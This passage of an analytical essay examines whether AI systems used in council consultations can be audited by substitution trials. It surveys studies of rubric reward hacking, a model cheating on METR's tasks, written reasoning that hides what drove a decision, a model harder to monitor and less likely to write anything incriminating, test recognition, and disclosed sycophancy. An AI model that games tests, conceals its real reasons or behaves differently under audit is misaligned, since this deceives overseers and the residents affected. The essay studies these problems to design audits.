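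O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a way round this, in which the system predicts how a court would rule and acts on the prediction. They point out that many legal duties on government never reach a court, and that the system would have to ignore its chances of hiding evidence or bribing a judge. The approach has a further weakness for consultation, because a system that aimed only to satisfy a court would be writing for the judge, as the sceptics accuse officials of doing. Kolt and colleagues would prefer systems that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct and don't simply avoid penalties. That is a better aim, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how anyone would tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

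The council could combine the two forms by using rules for the evidence and a standard for the verdict. Fixed rules would require it to record the starting probabilities and to keep every response and an exact copy of the system and its instructions. After the decision, an auditor or a court would choose the substitutions, using real letters from residents. The system couldn't have trained on those trials, because they wouldn't have existed during its training. Lawfare notes that standard sets of test questions can leak into training data, and this approach would reduce that danger.

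In a case like *Kohler*, the judges could then have an expert restore an argument that officials had left out of a summary and report how often the decision changed. Claimants would need money for that expert, and the council would need a contract that stopped the supplier from withdrawing the old version of the model. The court would also have to avoid substitutions that assumed the claimant was right about policy, so it would be safest substituting facts, such as the time of the last bus.

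## Could a trained system pass in form only?

The council could use its substitution trials to train the system, rewarding it for each pass, or use them only to check the finished system. Training changes a system in whatever way earns more reward, so a system trained on the trials might learn to weigh residents' arguments, or it might learn only to do what the trials detect.

Optimists think the council can safely train a system on a good enough test. They argue that if the trials cover enough kinds of argument, the system can pass reliably only by weighing arguments, much as a pupil who faces enough varied sums has to learn arithmetic. Pessimists think any fixed test becomes a target and loses its value, as Goodhart's law predicts. Others would use the test only for audits, never as a training reward, so that a pass remains useful evidence.

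None of the experiments below involved a public consultation, so applying them to one is an inference.

### Choosing a system or training it

Some invented figures show how much evidence the council could lose by training on its test. Suppose suppliers offer 100 systems, of which 20 really consider the responses. Of those 20, 80% pass the test, as do 10% of the other 80. If the council tests each system once, 16 genuine systems and 8 others pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a system is genuine from one in five to two in three.

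Suppose the suppliers train every system against the test until it passes. In the worst case, the training improves only what the test detects, so all 100 pass and the chance that a passing system is genuine is back to one in five. If the training also turned half of the 80 empty systems into genuine ones, 60 of the 100 would be genuine. But all 100 would pass in either case, so the council couldn't tell from the results which had happened.

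An audit can become less reliable in the same way. A supplier that adjusts its system after each failed audit and tries again is training the system to pass the audit, though more slowly.

### Scoring well on written criteria

A council would probably begin by listing what a good reply contains, such as a summary of the objection and a reason for rejecting it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains on lists like that. The models answered medical and scientific questions, each with weighted criteria. A second model marked which criteria an answer met, and the marks determined the reward. Three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers, but their marks were not used in training.

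With a weak marker, the reward kept rising after the panel's marks levelled off. In the medical experiment, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit at the first check and 65% at the end. With a better marker, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The markers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted material that was related to the criterion but didn't meet it. In the library example, a council's marker could make the third mistake by accepting a paragraph on transport links across the borough as an answer to the objection about the last bus.

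Better marking didn't solve the problem, because the criteria were also at fault. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way a reply can mislead is harder than listing what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in weight made the answers worse, though they show only that the two occurred together.

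The result is limited because all the judges were language models, the main experiments used a small model, and each setting had only one training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline in clinical consultations, where the trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. The score used in training rose, and the decline appeared only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training. But in dialogue and writing tasks, judges preferred the trained model, so training on written criteria doesn't always make answers worse.

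A total score can also hide declines in its components. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some component scores consistently fell as the total rose. A council that rewarded one overall score might get replies that were more courteous and thorough but dealt less well with the objections.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts. Both methods might improve the reward, but *Rubric Dropout* still relies on a second, stronger judge, kept out of training, to test whether its method works.

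### Ability or cheating

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). METR expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

Sol often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

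| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

A library decision has no hidden answer for a system to find, so the council's trials would give it fewer opportunities of this kind. But the council would face the same scoring question if the system changed its decision in a merit trial and its written reasoning showed that it had noticed it was being tested. The council could count that run as a pass or a failure, or discard it, and S might differ depending on the choice. The council should choose before it sees the results and publish the figures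 for all three options.

### Reasons that leave something out

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to the questions they gave models, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested newer systems in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Models rewarded in training for using hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the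 time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 publicly available models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so unfaithful reasons are common, but how common varies greatly between models. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was about half when the hint was the user's own opinion.

Another of Young's figures matters more for a consultation, because residents would normally see only the model's answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of their answers to users. Keyword searches are crude, however, and when Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

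A system may also decide before it writes any reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, sometimes before it had written a word. Altering that activity reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found the same for answers to questions.

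This only partly resembles the case of the council leaders who decided in January. A system processes everything in front of it, including the residents' letters, before it starts to write. It is closer to a councillor who reads every letter, makes up her mind and then writes her reasons. She hasn't predetermined the outcome, but the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision.

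*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) adds that for most models, but not GPT-4o, a model's step-by-step reasoning was almost as similar when it reached opposite conclusions on the same question as when it reached the same conclusion. A system that reasons this way could publish nearly the same analysis whether it closed the library or kept it open.

Written reasons still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help others predict what the models will do, although giving models more time to reason made little or no difference.

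The problem may be growing in the newest systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on reading its reasoning.

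### Training for honest reasons

The best evidence for the optimists is *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), which trained models on something close to a substitution test. Hase and Potts added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and rewarded reasoning that let another model predict what the first model would have answered without the cue. On a set of logic questions, a monitor that read the reasoning detected 12% of the cue's effects before training and 87% afterwards, with few false alarms. Detection also improved for kinds of cue that the model had not seen in training.

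In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and didn't mention her suggestion. After training, it still agreed with her, but wrote that people would usually consider this unacceptable and that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". Training had led the model to disclose that it was deferring to her, but hadn't made it defer less.

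Hase and Potts intended this, because they took no position on which evidence a model should rely on. But a council that trained a system only to give honest reasons might get one that sided with the longest letter and disclosed it. That system would meet the requirement that stated reasons match the real ones but still fail the substitution test.

The improvement barely extended to cues against an answer. On a scale where 100 means the monitor makes no mistakes, the score for these cues rose only from 53 to 57, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72. This could matter for consultations, since most objections are arguments against a proposal. However, the cues were blunt labels, such as a note marking an answer as incorrect, and a model might treat a resident's argument differently. Training on cues also did not help when the researchers altered the question in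 other ways.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that is close to the council's requirement. An explanation is faithful if it mentions an added factor when that factor changed the decision. Researchers can therefore train for that requirement directly, but they reward the system only for disclosing factors they thought to add.

Training a model against an imperfect detector can also teach it to satisfy the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes both honesty and evasion as possible results of such training. Its detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true, but also somewhat to patterns unrelated to truth.

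### What substitution trials can find

Substitution trials can reveal influences missing from a system's stated reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Their software generated factors that might affect the decisions, made paired versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared the decisions. It then checked whether the models had cited that factor as a reason.

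In one test, researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the added sentence reversed a decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In two applications with identical finances, it described the debts as insurmountable in one and outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

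It took 2,500 loan applications to detect such a small effect. The invented example of the four systems used only 200 trials of each kind, which gave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a council running a test that size could easily miss such a small effect. It could detect a system that ignored the residents more easily than one that slightly favoured well-written letters. Arcuschin and colleagues also admit that their software sometimes produced unlikely combinations, so a council would need people to check the altered letters.

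### When the system recognises a test

A system might consider the letters carefully in a test and less carefully in ordinary use. It would first have to tell the two apart, which current models can often do. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study by LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from ordinary use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen record from a test as more test-like than one from ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did best.

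The study measured what models can do when asked, so it doesn't show that they wonder about this unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. But a model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the older version recognised a test 12.5% of the time and the newer one 45.5%, while the rate at which they mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

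Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In other work, such effects varied in size and direction between models. A council therefore can't assume that a system will behave better under audit, or correct audit results by a fixed amount.

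The council can make the audit resemble ordinary work by using real proposals and letters. It can also rerun past consultations unchanged. If the system recommended closure in 18 of 20 real cases but in only 11 when an auditor reran the same files, the council would have reason to suspect that the audit had affected the result.

### The requirements one by one

The evidence weakens the duty to answer more than the other tests if a judge looks only at the text of the reply. Models can learn to write replies that score well without dealing with the point raised, and a good reply may leave out what decided the outcome. A council that scored replies in training would have particular reason to distrust a high score. A stricter version of the duty compares the stated reasons with the considerations that change the decision. It holds up better because the system can't meet it by writing well, but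 Hase and Potts's results suggest that a system could learn to disclose familiar kinds of influence and still omit others.

For the formative stage, a supplier that knows the council wants a starting probability below 90% can train the system to produce one. The supplier will find it harder to fake how the probability changes in reaction to strong responses if the auditor chooses those responses after the system is trained.

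Giving the public sufficient reasons requires finding out what drives the decision. The loan experiment suggests that trials can reveal this for specific facts and phrases, but an auditor will find only the influences that someone thinks to test. The experiments cast less doubt on the check for adequate time, which tests whether the system processed every response in full. The auditor should vary where the decisive fact appears, because a system could learn to read endings carefully and skim the rest if the fact were always at the end of the longest letter.

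Substitution trials on unseen cases remain the most reliable test of conscientious consideration. They measure how the decision changes, so the system can't pass by producing polite or thorough text. The unseen cases need to include new kinds of argument, not just new letters. If the trials always change a bus time, a repair bill or a number of children, a system could learn that changed numbers matter and respond correctly to every new letter containing one. It might still ignore a widower who explains that the library is the only place where he speaks to anyone. Its S would be high in training and in any audit that used the same sort of argument.

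The auditor therefore needs new kinds of argument as well as new examples. These are hardest to supply where the council most needs them, because a panel that discarded disputed trials would probably discard the widower's letter. A system could then learn to pass the remaining factual trials while ignoring much of what residents care about.

A second round of comments would help here, because residents' corrections are new and come from people who know the facts.

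### What to train on and what to keep back

Pessimists about training on a test are right when the test is a fixed list of criteria for written replies, at least in some subjects. But Hase and Potts show that training on a test can produce something useful. A council that refused to train its system on anything like the trials might also find that the system had never learned to weigh a resident's argument.

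The council would do better to divide the trials. It could train systems on some kinds of argument, use others to choose between finished systems, and have an auditor write the last set after a real decision. The trials it keeps back must differ in kind from those used in training, because two sets written by the same officers from the same template may share the same gaps. Dividing the trials gives the optimists a reward to train on and preserves an independent check.

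METR gives a related reason to keep some evidence out of training. It credited OpenAI with not training against Sol's written reasoning, because doing so would have pushed the model to conceal its intentions. The cheating METR found was a bad sign about the model, though detecting it suggested that the monitoring worked. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. If a council's system suddenly passed every audit, the council should likewise ask what had changed in the system's training.

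### Systems and ministers

A council can rerun a system on altered letters to see whether its decision changes, which is impossible with a minister. If a system had decided to close the Poverest Centre, the judges in *BUJ* could have weighed the results of such trials alongside the council's own account.

However, a court reviewing a minister's consultation can decide what to ask after the consultation is over. The Mayor's Office prepared a consultation document, a summary and a meeting with the deputy mayor, but it could hardly have known that the case would depend on whether the deputy mayor had heard Paul Kohler's argument for waiting. In *Clifford*, the judge could ask about the true purpose of the reforms because officials had written emails to one another without trying to pass a test.

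Officials can also learn from such cases, but even an official who studies every ruling sees only a few relevant ones in a career. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the model trained on 12,519 questions five times over, and its answers were scored throughout. A fixed test is therefore likely to stop detecting sham consultation much sooner for a trained system than for a department.

An auditor can also put new questions to a stored system, but once a trial is published, the supplier can train the next version on its questions, so the trial works best the first time. Courts publish their reasons so that public bodies can follow them, but an auditor of AI systems would have to publish enough for residents to trust the result without giving suppliers a complete set of trials to train on.

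A minister can also explain the decision to a judge, under the duty of candour, and may lose office over it. A system can produce an explanation, but the experiments on hints show that its explanation may prove little. It has no office to lose, so the people who chose and instructed it would have to answer for it. A court would want to ask them whether the supplier had trained the system on the trials it later passed. Further trials could not settle that, so the judge would have to rely on the supplier's records and witnesses, much as judges now rely on a minister's.
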